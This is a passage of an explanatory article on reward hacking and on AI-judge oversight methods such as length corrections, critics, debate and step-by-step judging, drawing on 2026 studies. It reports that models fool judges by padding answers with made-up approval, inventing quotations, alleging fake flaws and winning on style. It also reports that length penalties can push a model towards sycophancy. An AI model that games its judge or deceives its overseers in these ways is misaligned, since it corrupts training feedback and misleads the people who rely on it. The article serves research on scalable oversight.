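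Tests that only compare rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the model drifts further from its earlier behaviour. Removing a length term usually changes the spread of the rewards, so training may then push the model harder or less hard than before.

### What further testing has to include

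To find out what a correction did, researchers have to look at the answers a model gives after optimizing for the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing these answers with those produced under the uncorrected reward is enough, as long as researchers measure true quality and every irrelevant feature they are worried about. This proof is short because exactly those measurements define the four outcomes.

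Researchers can sometimes test a correction without a full training run, either by having a model write many answers to each prompt and using the reward model to pick one, or by training the model briefly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

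Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to show that a bias had gone and had not moved elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better results after optimization but did not measure the other features they needed to. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on quality after optimization.

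Measuring quality is easy enough for trivia and maths, where someone already knows the answers. For an argument about a disputed policy, researchers often rely on another judge, which may have the same biases as the reward model.

They also have to decide which features to track. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore push a model towards telling people they are right. That did not happen significantly in the Llama experiment, but the researchers know this only because they measured it. A feature can change unnoticed if nobody tracks it. Similarly, ETS's filter caught BABEL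 essays but would miss padding it had not learned to recognize.

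## Can opposing arguments or checks on claims make judges rely less on surface features?

A critic who points out mistakes can help a judge reject wrong answers, as long as the judge checks what the critic says. In a 2026 experiment, a language model went much longer without learning to fool an AI judge when it was trained with a critic. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit the critic fooled the judge by writing more.

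### What padding cannot supply

A critic can give the judge new information about an argument, while length corrections only change how much length counts. Someone who has just read the long argument about summer might also read this reply: "Earth comes closest to the Sun in January, not July." From those ten words, the judge can tell which claim in the 80-word argument to look up, and the arguer could not answer the reply by adding another paragraph about stoves.

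A program can do some of the checking too, such as confirming that a quotation appears in its source. Or the judge can assess one small step of the argument at a time, without seeing the rest.

A critic can also be wrong. Someone might answer the short, sound argument with "Earth comes closest to the Sun in July", which is false but just as brief and confident as the true reply. Only a judge who looks up the date will benefit from the true reply and ignore the false one.

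### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards each for winning. The hope is that honest answers are easier to defend, so training will make the systems more honest.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a simple version at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is like RLHF but gets its feedback from an AI model.) Each round of training works like this:

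1. The model writes a solution to a maths problem.
2. The same model, now in the role of critic, reads the solution and argues that it is wrong, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. An LLM judge reads both and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
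5. Training makes high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely. The judge never changes.

After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solutions get better.

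This can work because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones. If a forceful critic lowers both figures by 20 points, the gap is still 50 points, and training still favours correct solutions. But if the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 2 percent of correct solutions and 1 percent of wrong ones, the solver has almost nothing to learn from.

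In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts, so they set a limit and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far a critique exceeded it. A drawback of the limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

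### What the critic changed

The problems resembled those in the AIME maths competition. The solver and critic were a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They wanted to know how much reward hacking took place, meaning how far the model raised its reward without getting better at maths. They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

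MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance.

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are correct. The judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the model then learns to make its wrong answers more convincing and the judge accepts 24 of them, the MCC falls to 0.14. The share of answers accepted rises from 72 to 87 percent, and the reward rises with it.

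Without a critic, the reward kept rising during training while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on new problems was also slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. Avoiding the decline probably matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

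One solution from late in the training without a critic shows how the judge came to accept wrong answers. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile in that order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch.

The solution assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and come first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the others before it arrives. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is 704. The judge accepted the solution, although it included no check of this assumption and went on for several paragraphs with made-up approval from the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find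 flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the experiment).

This invented approval, a form of padding, appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training without a critic, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Late solutions from the runs with a critic did not contain it, although they still contained unjustified shortcuts.

Slower learning may also explain part of the delay in reward hacking, because training with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and they warn that their statistics overstate how certain the higher peak is.

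The experiment doesn't show whether a critic makes a judge less responsive to length in general. Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on the solutions and did not have the judge compare short and long versions of the same solution.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how critics affect judges, and did not train any of the models. A stronger model solved programming problems or abstract grid puzzles, and a weaker one judged the answers. In some tests, the judge read only the solver's defence of its answer, a setup researchers call consultancy. In others, it also read comments from a critic, which was free to agree with the solver.

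They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 70 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41 out of 100.

Elasky and colleagues also examined samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked the answer, consultancy | Judge checked the answer, debate |
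|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes in macro-F1 are not significant. In the other pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The Qwen gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, since it fell to 7.3 points when they were simpler.

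Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge still checked the answer itself. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. These two problems occurred together, and there were only five pairings, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

All of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal between solver and critic made no difference. The statement didn't help simply by giving the judge more to read. In a separate test, two copies of the solver each wrote and defended an answer, without a critic, and the judge did no better than with a single copy in one Qwen pairing and 5.6 points worse in the other.

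Readers who know a subject rely less on length, and a judge that can check answers itself similarly gains less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen judge with one as large as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit meant to keep readers' attention.

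The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In the consultancy version, where a single model argued for one statement, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change.

A group that starts at 41 percent would reach about 50 percent by guessing, so part of its gain isn't evidence that debate helps. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Both sides of the debate had the same word limit, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one side can write more.

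AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall was not significant.

### Earlier debates and verified quotations

Earlier debate experiments often used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. As both Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not significantly help people answer these questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between skilled humans beat consultancy when the judge could not see the passage, but debate with GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters, again with the passage hidden from the judge. The same year, an earlier study led by Kenton found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

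Debaters who have read a hidden passage can supply facts the judge lacks, so these successes don't show that debate helps a judge recognize a bad argument. But having a passage to quote from means the evidence can be checked automatically. In Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of Claude 2 argued for different answers and marked every quotation from the passage. A program compared each quotation with the passage and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

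A debater can't get an invented quotation past this check by writing more or sounding confident. But it can still mislead with an accurate quotation, for example by leaving out the next sentence. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount stayed roughly constant during training.

Training debaters to win did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, but Radhakrishnan was also training it on the correct answers, and those figures compare earlier and later versions of the judge across the same range of debaters. When he looked at the debaters' strength separately, he found no strong effect. Judges did much worse when one debater was stronger than the other, which is a problem if the stronger one defends the wrong answer.

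Other researchers had better results from training or selecting debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters against copies of themselves also made judges more accurate. In both experiments, the debaters had information that the judge did not.

### Can the critic win on style?

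The main objection to debate is that the judge still decides who wins. If surface features sway the judge, training may reward the more persuasive side, even if it is wrong.

Google DeepMind's critic lends this objection some support. Even with a word limit, it used bold type and capital letters and told the judge to reject solutions for their supposedly catastrophic flaws. The judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language. The critic was instructed by default to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because doing so earned no reward.

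This did more damage when the judge was weaker. In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues also describe a training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

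Speaking order can matter as well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant bias towards the second speaker when debaters took turns. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but judges who compared arguments side by side gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. An argument can therefore be rated more highly without being more persuasive. These results don't show that false arguments have an advantage, because the questions had no known right answers.

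Supporters of debate reply that it is easier to point out a flaw than to hide one from an opponent who is looking for it. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a solution relied on a minimum value that the problem did not allow. The critic explained the mistake in fewer than 100 words, and the judge followed the explanation and rejected the answer. In another, the critic made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed it. The drop in accepted wrong answers in Elasky and colleagues' experiments also supports this reply.

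But a critic may find a flaw and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned the task well. When they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. A critic may also be able to allege flaws that don't exist as well as point out real ones easily.

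Letting the solver respond may help counter invented flaws. With the weakened judge, a rebuttal from the solver made verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the critics had not been trained to win. Those critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, so the solver had few false accusations to rebut.

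### Judging one step at a time

Another way to limit a debater's influence is to break a claim into steps so small that the judge can check each one without relying on anyone's explanation. Suppose a judge can only add two numbers at a time, and a debater claims that a list of eight numbers adds to 92. The debater must give a total for each half of the list, say 50 and 42, and the judge checks that these make 92. The opponent then challenges one half, and the debater splits it into two pairs and gives their totals. The judge checks that these add to the total for that half, the opponent challenges one pair, and the judge adds its two numbers to check the debater's total.

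If the original total is wrong, at least one half is wrong or the halves don't add up to the total, and the same is true at the next step. An opponent who always challenges a wrong part will expose the error after at most three additions. For a list of 1,024 numbers, ten additions are enough. The debater gains nothing by writing a longer explanation, because the judge looks only at the sums. But the rules must count refusing to split a total as a loss. Otherwise, a debater with a good reputation could just insist that its total is right.

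A stricter version would have the judge assess each step without seeing any of the others. Kenton and colleagues asked the solver to write its solution in short numbered steps, but the judge still saw the whole solution, so they did not test whether judging steps in isolation works. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary training and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format made the maths harder for the model. They also had the judge choose between two complete solutions, hoping that a correct one would expose a wrong one, but this led to faster reward hacking than judging one solution at a time.

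Ordinary arguments are harder to divide than sums. In the long argument about summer, a judge could look up the date on its own, but would need the earlier claims to assess the last sentence, which introduces its conclusion with "therefore". Someone also has to check that the steps together support the conclusion. A rubric also splits a judgment into small parts, but an answer mostly earns credit for including certain points, whereas in a step-by-step check of an argument every step has to be right.

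Requiring a judge to accept every step can create a bias against long arguments. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of good steps, and these mistakes are independent, a sound argument with 5 steps passes about 90 percent of the time, but one with 50 steps passes only 36 percent of the time.
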